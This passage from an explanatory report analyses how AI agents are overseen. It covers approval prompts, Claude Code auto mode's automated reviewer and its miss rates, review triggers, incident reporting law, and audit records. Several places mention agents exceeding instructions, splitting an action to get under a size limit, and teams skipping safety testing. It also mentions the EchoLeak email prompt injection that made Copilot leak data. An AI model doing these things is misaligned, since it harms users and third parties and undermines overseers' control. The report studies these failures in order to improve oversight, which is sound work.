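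Yan also tested a design in which a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user for approval. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved them 46% of the time. So even a model that flags every unrequested action may prevent only about half of them if a person then makes the decision.

A third group of 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study cannot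 establish that.

### How the automated reviewer decides

The engineering description in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the reviewer handles an action:

1. Some actions skip it. The agent may read and search files, and may edit files inside the current project, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Narrow rules written by the user also still apply, but auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
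2. For everything else, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the exact command. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the results that came back from the agent's tools.
3. A fast first check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a slower check reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
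4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent learns why and may look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anybody, the software ends its process.

The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside the organisation, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or interfere with shared systems or other people's work. The reviewer then checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a program's code, does not authorise the agent to delete the copies that colleagues share.

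Under most rules, a clear instruction from the user can make an action acceptable. The exceptions are actions in the category Anthropic calls "hard deny", which the reviewer is meant to refuse even if the user asks for them. These include sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add others. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

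Using both checks blocks fewer harmless actions than using the first alone, but misses more dangerous ones. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first check alone. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

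In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. This mistake seems especially likely with standing permissions, because a broad instruction can look like consent to almost anything the agent does months later.

A reviewer of this kind would probably help the landlord catch wrongful eviction notices. The instruction to adjust charges doesn't mention eviction, so a notice should stand out. If the 17% miss rate from coding carried over, about two wrongful notices a year would get through instead of twelve.

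Automated review would do almost nothing about the £4 error. The reviewer would see the landlord's instruction and the request to add £4, but not the lease or the account balance that the agent had read. A £4 charge on a tenant's account is what the landlord authorised, so neither the automated reviewer nor a person shown the same short prompt would have a reason to object.

With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would also needlessly block 80 of the 20,000 adjustments each month. If the agent worked in one long session, it would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 adjustments, or roughly a week, and then stop or go back to asking for approval. A landlord would need to set the limit by the day or by the number of actions.

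### How far the evidence reaches

Anthropic designed the comparison and was studying its own product, shortly before making it the default for many customers. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer responsible for a company's customer database would probably be more careful. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

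The study is therefore good evidence that automated review is better than clicking "approve" out of habit, as many people do, but it provides less evidence about careful review by someone who knows the system. Anthropic's engineers similarly wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and the August announcement still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

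Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

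This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have chosen differently. Flagging could also create a gap between the modes by itself, so the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions can't stand in for the rate among all sessions. In a hypothetical example, six of 1,000 manual sessions and six of 1,000 automated ones involve serious harm. The safety system flags 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automated ones, including all the harmful ones. The rate among flagged sessions is then 6% for manual and 2.4% for automated, even though the rate among all sessions is 0.6% for both.

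Independent test results are more mixed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode in April on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. They found a miss rate of 81% across 253 actions that changed something, largely because the agent could make the change by editing files that the reviewer never checked. Anthropic has since revised the reviewer, so this figure may not describe the current version, but it shows that the reviewer's effectiveness depends heavily on which actions skip review.

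*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of unnecessary actions a safeguard would allow, weighted by how much harm each could do. Auto mode allowed about 30%, while four research systems allowed between 8% and 13%. A simple list of permitted tools, with no check on amounts or recipients, would have allowed 36%. However, auto mode refused no more than 2.5% of the legitimate actions it was tested on, while the research systems refused between 5% and 40% of the same actions. Auto mode faced fewer test actions overall, so the comparison is rough. The tasks involved banking, travel and office work, so they are closer to the landlord's case than the coding tests are.

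The August data cover only Claude Code, but automated review is spreading beyond programming. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

There is also little evidence about people outside the user's organisation. Some of the reviewer's rules protect others, for example by stopping an agent from cancelling a job that may belong to a colleague. But the reviewer mainly checks whether the user authorised the action, and tenants have no say in what their landlord authorises. The comparison of real sessions likewise counted only harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It would not have counted the harm to tenants if a landlord had told an agent to add an unjustified £4 to every bill.

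### Teams of agents

Adding more agents to check each other's work does not reliably help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Nobody could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

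With three of the five Claude models tested, the team's program caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, about 35 for two others, and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a more capable model does not reliably make a team safer or less safe.

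The researchers attributed much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. The link was much weaker on the news task.

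Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any part of it, worked considerably better. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable.

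All the teams ran on Claude models, and the tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost, so other teams may behave differently. Still, the finding suggests a weakness in reviewing actions one at a time. If the landlord split the billing among several agents, one of them, or a person, would need to be responsible for checking that tenants get the right bill.

### Whether automated review counts as human oversight

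Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, even if an automated reviewer catches more dangerous actions than a person does. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override its decisions, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

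According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk covered by the Act, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

An automated reviewer is not a natural person, so it cannot meet these duties alone. But neither article generally requires a person to approve every action. Article 14 requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and an automated reviewer could be one of them. A sensible reading is that a deployer may let software check individual actions, as long as a competent person monitors the agent and can intervene.

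The word "effectively" is also a reason not to rely on prompts alone. If a company's staff approve 97% of prompts, many of them unread, its oversight may not be effective even though a human is in the loop. The deployer would have to consider which decisions a person can realistically make well.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the two articles will work for agents. They argue that Article 14 assumes a person can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and then halt or reverse it. An agent may act too quickly for that, and some of its actions are irreversible. A stop button also works only if someone recognises in time that they should press it. Khan's tests, in which actions took effect after the software had reported them as cancelled, support this part of the criticism.

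They also see a gap between the two articles. A provider must design a system for human oversight and may leave some of the measures for the deployer to carry out, but in their view Article 26 does not clearly oblige the deployer to do so. It mainly requires the deployer to observe the system and suspend its use if a risk appears. That reading can be challenged, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. It lets them organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures", which suggests that lawmakers expected them to implement those measures. Courts or regulators may have to settle the question.

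Many agents will fall outside both articles. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an agent counts as high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that adjusts a private landlord's charges probably would not qualify, even if the landlord operated in the EU.

The duties do not yet apply to the systems that qualify. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but businesses worried that the technical standards for compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. On 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay, as CADE reports in *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems,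 and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Until then, a deployer that leaves the approval of every action to an automated reviewer does not breach Article 26, although it remains responsible under other laws for what its agent does.

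## What should trigger a human review

People can't usefully check all 20,000 of the landlord's adjustments, so the landlord has to decide which cases a person should see. A review trigger is a condition that sends an action, or an agent's record over some period, to a human. "Any refund over £500" is a trigger, and so is "the first working day of each month".

### When a review is worth its cost

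A review does some good only if the action would have caused harm and the reviewer notices. Its expected benefit is therefore the chance of harm, *p*, times the loss, *L*, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, *d*. If a review costs *c*, it is worth sending the action to a human when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Better reviewers make it worthwhile to check many more actions. Suppose a harmful action would cost £1,000 and a review costs £2, the price of six minutes' work at £20 an hour. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, a review is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 1.5%. If the reviewer catches 90%, that threshold falls to 0.22%.

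The cost should include delays and any harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. The loss should include everyone's losses, but a deployer can apply the formula without counting other people's. The landlord gains £4 from each overcharge, so if they counted only their own losses, they would never find the error worth reviewing.

Reviewing single adjustments for this error doesn't pay, even if the landlord counts the tenants' losses. With a 2.5% chance of a £4 error, a review by a perfect reviewer is worth ten pence on average. Reviewing a whole month of adjustments can pay, because the fault costs tenants £2,000 a month. If examining the month's record costs £200, the review pays as long as the chance that such a fault exists, times the chance of finding it, is above 10%. Triggers for small, frequent errors should therefore send a person the agent's record instead of a single action.

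### Clues in a single action

Nobody knows the exact chance that a particular action will cause harm, so triggers rely on features that software can observe. The simplest is the type of action. For example, a rule can require a person to approve every eviction notice. Ordinary software can enforce this rule, and it applies however confident the agent is. Such rules miss harm from types of action that are usually safe, including the same harm done by another route, such as an ordinary email telling a tenant to leave.

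Reversibility is another useful feature, which Tomašev and colleagues use to choose the response when a step fails. If the system can undo the step, it may hand the work to another agent automatically. If the step is irreversible and important, the system must stop or bring in a human. Their examples of irreversible actions include trades, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider, while drafting an email is reversible. Many actions, though, are reversible only for a while. The landlord can easily remove a charge before the bill goes out, but a later refund won't help much if the tenant has already missed another payment because of the charge.

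A limit on transaction size catches an error that turns £40 into £4,000. It misses anything below the limit, and an agent can get around it by splitting an action into smaller ones. For example, if a £90 adjustment is blocked, the agent may try two of £45.

An action could also trigger human review if it affects someone other than the delegator. This would help protect people whom an automated reviewer tends to overlook because it mainly checks what the user authorised. In the landlord's case, this trigger is far too broad because every adjustment affects a tenant. Even a trigger limited to actions that leave someone worse off would send every correct increase to review along with the wrong ones. It would probably work best combined with another criterion, such as irreversibility.

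In some designs, the agent decides when it needs help. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) have the agent consult four layers of written rules before each consequential action, covering the whole organisation, the workflow, that agent and the situation. The agent then goes ahead, corrects its plan or asks a human. This could reveal conflicts between rules that a fixed limit would miss, and Bandara and colleagues report more consistent compliance in their case studies than when rules were enforced from outside.

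Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, that hostile text can manipulate its reasoning, and that current models are often overconfident when they are wrong. An agent that has misread a lease will probably act on the mistake without reporting any doubt. An agent's reported uncertainty is useful as an extra trigger for review, but it shouldn't replace the others.

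### Clues in the agent's record

Running totals can reveal errors that look harmless one at a time, because a consistent error adds up in proportion to the number of actions, while random variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose the landlord's correct adjustments average zero, with a standard deviation of £20. Over 20,000 adjustments, the monthly total has a standard deviation of about £2,800, which is enough to hide a £2,000 overcharge. After eight months, the overcharge has reached £16,000 and the standard deviation only £8,000. A total that high would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so it justifies a closer look, but by then the agent has made 4,000 wrong charges.

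A narrower total can reveal the fault much sooner. If the agent normally makes 100 additions of exactly £4 a month, the fault raises the number to 600 in its first month. The landlord would have to be counting £4 additions to notice, and few people would think to do that before they knew about the error. Software can keep separate totals for every amount, reason and building, but each extra total adds false alarms.

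Totals are easier to keep for money than for information. An agent may be allowed to look up each of a thousand records and still learn more from them together than its task requires. Surapani and colleagues conclude that only an audit afterwards can detect this build-up, not checks on single calls.

Software can also learn what an agent normally does and flag any change. Surapani and colleagues suggest monitoring the order in which the agent uses its tools, the details of its requests, the resources it opens and the chain of agents involved. This might catch a stolen credential or a bad software update even if nobody predicted what the problem would look like. But the method treats past behaviour as the standard. If the agent has overcharged 500 tenants a month since its first day, the software will treat the overcharging as normal, and the annual rent increase would probably trigger more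 alarms than the overcharging does.

Tomašev and colleagues would also respond when an agent becomes slow, exceeds its budget, stops answering or produces work that fails a check. These signs are easy to monitor, but they mostly show that a job is going badly for the delegator. An agent could overcharge tenants while still working quickly, staying within budget and responding.

Repeated blocks by an automated reviewer can show that an agent is trying different ways to do something it isn't allowed to do. Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row can catch this, but it misses anything the reviewer consistently allows and any agent that gets past the reviewer on its second attempt.

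### Reviews by the calendar and reports from outside

A time-based trigger brings in a person on a fixed date, whether or not anything looks wrong. How often this should happen depends on how fast harm builds up. Suppose a fault like the £4 error appears about once a year, and a £200 review always finds it. With *T* months between reviews, each fault lasts for *T*/2 months on average and costs tenants £1,000 × *T*. The average monthly cost in pounds, counting both the reviews and the faults, is

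200/*T* + (1/12) × 1,000 × *T*.

This is lowest, at about £258, when reviews are roughly six or seven weeks apart. It rises to £283 with monthly reviews and £317 with quarterly ones, so the exact interval matters little within that range, but yearly reviews bring it to over £1,000. Scheduled reviews help much less with eviction notices, because a tenant who receives one the day after a review can't wait six weeks for the next review.

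Outside reports, such as a tenant's complaint or a query from a bank, can reveal faults that no internal measure covers. However, they usually arrive after the harm has occurred, and people seldom report losses as small as £4.

### False alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 20 of 20,000 actions are harmful, and a detector catches 89% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 18 real alarms and 200 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

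That can still be good enough. If each harmful action still costs £1,000 and each review £2, reviewing all 20,000 actions would cost more than it saved, because the average chance of harm is 0.1%, below the 0.22% threshold even for the better reviewer. Among the flagged actions the chance is 8%, well above the 1.5% threshold for the worse reviewer. Reviewing the 218 flagged actions costs £436 and prevents about £16,000 of losses if the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones, or about £2,400 if the reviewer catches 13.6%.

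If harm is ten times rarer, with only two harmful actions among the 20,000, the same detector raises about 202 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are real. Review is then worthwhile only with the better reviewer.

These calculations use a fixed catch rate for the reviewer, but approval fatigue would probably lower it as false alarms accumulate. Tomašev and colleagues say designers need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and they expect the number to vary with the task. They also warn that triggers can fire too often, for example when a task passes back and forth between barely qualified agents, and suggest cooling-off periods.

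Grouping similar alarms into one case would be safer than ignoring any that arrive during a cooling-off period, since the second alarm may concern a different tenant. If there are still too many to review, staff can start with those where a minute of review is expected to prevent the most harm. They would then check a doubtful eviction notice before hundreds of doubtful £10 refunds.

### Triggers for the landlord's agent

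The two faults in the landlord example need different triggers:

| Trigger | Possible setting | £4 errors | Wrongful eviction notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Any eviction notice | Missed | Held for approval |
| Reversibility | Anything the landlord cannot undo | Missed, because refunds are possible | Held for approval |
| Size | Any adjustment above £50 | Missed | Missed, because a notice has no amount |
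| Effect on others | Anything that leaves a tenant worse off | Flagged along with every correct increase | Held for approval |
| Agent's uncertainty | The agent reports doubt | Probably missed | Held only if the agent reports doubt |
| Running total | Additions, grouped by amount and reason | Probably found, in the first month at best | Probably missed |
| Change from past behaviour | A departure from the last three months | Found only if the fault is new | Perhaps flagged at first, then treated as normal |
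| Repeated blocks | Three in a row | Missed | Missed if the reviewer allows the first attempt |
| Elapsed time | A review every month | Probably found within a month or two | Found after the tenant has received it |
| Outside reports | Any complaint | Mostly missed | Found after the tenant has received it |

A sensible minimum would be to require a person's approval for every eviction notice and to check the totals monthly. Approval is affordable even if the landlord wants the agent to prepare notices. Suppose the agent prepares 20 justified notices a month as well as the wrongful one, a wrongful notice costs a tenant £5,000 on average, and a half-hour review costs £10 and catches half of the wrongful notices. Each £10 review then saves tenants about £119 on average.

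### Where to place the checkpoint

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) treats human checkpoints as part of an application's design. Work pauses at each checkpoint until a person gives permission, clarifies something or supplies other input.

An agent has to pause for review before it takes a step that nobody can undo. If the review starts only when a notice reaches a tenant, the reviewer can apologise and cancel it, but the tenant may already have started looking for another home. The pause should also come late enough for the reviewer to see the final version of the action. A manager who approves a plan to "write to tenants in arrears" hasn't seen which tenants the agent will choose or what it will write. Surapani and colleagues similarly point out that a digital signature can prove that the holder of a key approved something, but not that a person understood and intended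 the particular effect.

The best time for a human to review an eviction notice is therefore just before the agent sends it. The agent can look up the account, read the lease and draft the notice on its own, then wait. The software must also pause any parallel work that could have the same effect, since Khan found that other actions can go ahead while an agent waits for approval.

The software needs a default in case nobody answers a review request. If nobody approves an eviction notice, the system should leave it unsent and alert someone else. But doing nothing can be unsafe. An agent that controls a boiler might need to keep it at a safe temperature until someone replies.

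A deployer can also create a checkpoint by delaying actions that don't need to happen immediately. If the landlord holds all adjustments until shortly before the monthly bills go out, software can calculate totals for the whole batch, and staff can correct the charges before any tenant pays.

### What the reviewer should see

Someone deciding whether to approve an agent's eviction notice needs to see the notice, the tenant it concerns, the permission the agent is relying on, and the lease terms and account balance that supposedly justify it. Those records should come directly from the landlord's systems, because an agent that has misread the balance will probably repeat the mistake in its summary. The reviewer should also know what triggered the review and whether anyone can undo the action, and should be able to ask for more evidence before approving or rejecting the notice.

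Reading extra information takes time, but that time usually costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, people took 17 seconds longer with the best prompt than with the shortest, but the share of harmful requests they refused was 31 percentage points higher. If their time costs £20 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about nine pence. If approving a harmful request could lose £1,000, the better prompt is worth using whenever the chance that a request is harmful is above about 0.03%.

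When an alarm is about a running total, the reviewer needs to see how the month compares with earlier ones, which kinds of charge have grown, and a few complete accounts to recalculate by hand.

### Dangers that nobody listed

One objection is that nobody can list every dangerous event in advance. Luo and Leon-Garcia explain why making such a list is harder for agents than for ordinary software. A conventional program's code largely limits what it normally does, whereas an agent chooses among actions that include rare, harmful ones developers cannot easily anticipate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that models may show new capabilities after deployment, so audits done beforehand may not prevent every incident.

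Periodic and random reviews can catch some dangers that nobody thought to list as triggers. A random check is likely to find an error that happens 500 times a month, but very unlikely to find one that happens once.

Another response is to list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. Luo and Leon-Garcia call the permitted range a behavioural envelope and have software outside the agent enforce it. A deployer could send any action outside the envelope to a person for review, including actions nobody had anticipated. This would probably cause many unnecessary reviews at first, and it wouldn't catch harm inside the envelope, such as the £4 error.

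Human review is unlikely to stop rare, unforeseen and irreversible events in time when they look like permitted actions. It is better to narrow the agent's permissions so that even the worst action they allow is bearable.

### Incident reports as triggers for regulators

A fault that one company finds in an agent may also affect hundreds of other companies that use it. Regulators need some way to learn about such faults, and incident reports can prompt them to investigate, much as an alarm prompts a deployer's staff.

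*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting to AI the adverse event reporting systems that governments already use for medicines, medical devices and transport. In these systems, companies and others report harmful or unexpected events to a central body, which looks for patterns. Designers must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to send it and how soon, who may see it, and which penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues argue that such a system would help regulators because companies know more about their own products than regulators do, and because some risks appear only in use.

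They recommend making reports compulsory at first only for narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary for less serious harm. A broad or vague duty could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports, as false alarms can overwhelm a reviewer. Their case rests on experience in other industries and seems convincing for severe events. It is weaker for small losses spread over many people, since a company that profits from a £4 error has little reason to report it voluntarily.

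Near misses, in which something goes wrong but nobody is seriously harmed, are valuable because they can reveal a fault before it injures anyone. If the landlord's staff stop a wrongful eviction notice, the tenant loses nothing, but the agent could make the same mistake elsewhere.

In March 2026, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, left near misses out of its new incident reporting rules. Firms need not report a failed attack or a problem they contained in time under these rules, although a more general duty to inform the regulator may still apply. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) requires a firm to report an operational incident if it reasonably believes the incident could cause consumers intolerable harm from which they cannot easily recover, or could threaten the soundness of firms or the stability of markets. Most firms must report as soon as practicable and within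 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets this test, while payment firms have four hours from first detecting it. The rules take effect on 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026).

The FCA has since said it will go further. On 19 October 2026 Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. Legal 500 reports that the FCA confirmed it will extend its rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Much will depend on how it defines a near miss. In the false-alarm example, a single agent produced about 18 real alarms. If each one that led a reviewer to stop the agent's action counted as a near miss, the FCA could receive far more reports than it could read.

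The extension may still do little about small losses. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly charges 500 customers £4 each. Under the March guidance, linked events with the same root cause can count as one incident, so the bank should consider the £2,000 as a whole. But customers can easily recover from losing £4, so the bank probably wouldn't have to report the incident.

Other governments' plans are less definite. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised on 12 October to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, with details to follow. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected that the announcement contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She warned that any reporting duty might apply only to operators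 of essential services that suffer an incident, not to AI companies. In November, Australia's government accepted recommendations to consider deadlines for reporting incidents involving agents, but this created no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count because the harm has to have happened. Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports until the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, and it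 probably wouldn't cover the landlord's agent even then.

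## Auditing what agents have done

A regulator can act on an incident report only if somebody has found out what the agent did. Nobody was watching when the landlord's agent added £4 to 500 tenants' charges, so somebody has to discover the error afterwards. In an audit, someone other than the agent examines the agent's past actions. The auditor needs a record good enough to judge each action by and a sensible way to choose which actions to examine.

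### What an action record has to contain

Most agent software keeps a log. For one of the wrong charges, it might contain a line with the time, the name of a function in the billing system, an account number, "£4.00" and "success". A programmer can use that line to work out why the agent crashed, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether the tenant owed the £4, because it doesn't record a reason for the charge, a permission or anyone's name.

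Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the authority behind it, to whoever is responsible, and to a procedure that can question the action and change its consequences. They follow the scholar Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as having to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can ask questions, pass judgment and demand a correction. By that standard, a landlord who keeps a perfect log isn't accountable if no outsider can question it.

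An action record is the stored evidence that links one action to its permission, its effect and the person responsible. The entries below are invented, but the categories mostly follow lists by Shi and DiFranzo and by Surapani and colleagues:

| Part of the record | Entry for one £4 charge | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that also appears on the tenant's bill | Whether different logs concern the same charge |
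| Permission | The head of rents' token and the version of the £50 rule in force that day | Whether the agent was allowed to make the charge |
| Request | "Update service charges for April" | Whether the charge was part of the task |
| Evidence | The lease clause and account balance, as the agent read them | Whether the tenant owed the money |
| Effect | The balance before and after | What changed |
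| Checks | The automated reviewer's decision and any human approval | Who or what let the charge through |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and the software around it | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Responsibility | The rents manager, who can order a refund | Who has to explain and correct it |

The evidence is the most important part for finding the £4 error. Without it, an auditor sees only that an authorised agent made a charge within its limit.

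Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. They consider an action taken with a valid credential but no traceable human sponsor more dangerous than one taken with no credential, because the first passes every formal check.

Actions are harder to trace when several agents are involved. If the charges agent asks another agent to write to a tenant, and each keeps its own log with its own numbering, an auditor may not be able to tell which instruction led to the letter. A shared identifier solves this within one company. Surapani and colleagues consider matching records across companies an open problem.

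Records may also lack such evidence because organisations keep them for other reasons. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 74% said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 31% to comply with laws and regulations. Organisations recorded information about the system's users in 41% of responses, but about other people affected by its results in only 9%. The respondents came from an online panel and most had five years' experience or less, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

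### The seven-stage path

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages, with questions to answer at each. For the £4 charge, they would work like this:

1. **Permission.** Who authorised the action, and what does that authority cover? The head of rents allowed adjustments of up to £50.
2. **Action.** Which step changed something outside the agent? It was the change to the tenant's balance, since reading the lease changed nothing.
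3. **Trace.** What evidence connects the request, the rule and the effect, and who can see it? A bare line in a log would fail here.
4. **Checkpoint.** Where could someone still have stopped the action? If the landlord holds all adjustments until the bills go out, staff can stop it at that point.
5. **Validation.** Who or what checked the result, using which evidence, and could they block it?
6. **Recovery.** What can the landlord undo, and how quickly? A refund returns the £4, but it doesn't reverse a late fee that the tenant paid because of it.
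7. **Contestation.** Who may challenge the charge, how do they identify it, and who reviews the challenge?

The stages have to work together on the same action. When a tenant calls about a charge, detailed logs and a complaints line don't help if the complaints staff can't find that charge in the logs. Some actions don't need every stage. Looking up a balance changes nothing, so it doesn't need a recovery stage.

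Shi and DiFranzo did not test whether organisations that can answer these questions cause less harm. The path is useful for finding gaps, but an organisation could answer all seven questions and still run a bad agent.

### The audit of 63 public documents

Shi and DiFranzo used their 63 public documents to see how much of this path a reader could reconstruct. The set consisted of 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. For each document, they coded whether it described a control clearly, partly or unclearly, or showed that the control was absent:

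| Control | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Route to challenge | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the control did not apply to one document.)

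The standard for "clear" was strict. A second check by the same model did not automatically count as independent validation, retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a feedback form counted as a route to challenge only if the document explained who would review the complaint. The only document with a clear route to challenge was a general paper on designing AI that people can contest, so no document about an actual agent had one.

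The results depend heavily on how the coder separated "clear" from "partial". Counting both raises checkpoints from 6 to 46, recovery from 2 to 40 and routes to challenge from 1 to 29, compared with 55 for tool use and 60 for traces. Tool use and traces are still the easiest to find, but the gap is much smaller. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no independent check of it.

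The counts come from public documents chosen for their technical detail, so they can't establish how many working agents have these controls. They are better evidence that outsiders can usually learn what an agent can do, but will struggle to learn how anyone would stop it, check it or repair the damage.

### What incident investigators need

When an audit finds a wrong action, somebody has to work out why it happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes into the way developers built the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how it handled the task. The £4 charge could have any of these causes:

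- An update may have changed how the agent calculates fees. Investigators would need a log of changes to the model and the software around it.
- The lease database may have supplied a fee that no longer applies. Investigators would need to know exactly what the database returned that day.
- The agent may have misread a correct clause. Investigators would need everything the model received and produced, including any reasoning it wrote out before acting.

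The landlord would have to reverse the update in the first case and correct the database in the second. If the landlord refunded the tenants without knowing the cause, the error would recur the next month. The agent's written reasoning can help, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators should therefore treat it as a lead to check against other evidence.

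They use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate how much information can be missing. Copilot can read users' email, and researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make it reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. But the public information doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. Outsiders also can't properly judge the fix without records of what the model received and documentation of Microsoft's defences.

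Investigators who want to rerun an incident need the same version of the model and the same settings, including the random seed, the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable.

Ezell and colleagues recommend including a redacted account in the incident report and keeping the complete logs for investigators who request them. Developers would keep the logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation began. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. If the landlord relied on a 30-day log and reviewed the agent every six weeks, the records from the first 12 days of each six-week period would be gone before the review. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could also arrange for the companies to store no data by default, which may make a full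 investigation impossible.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

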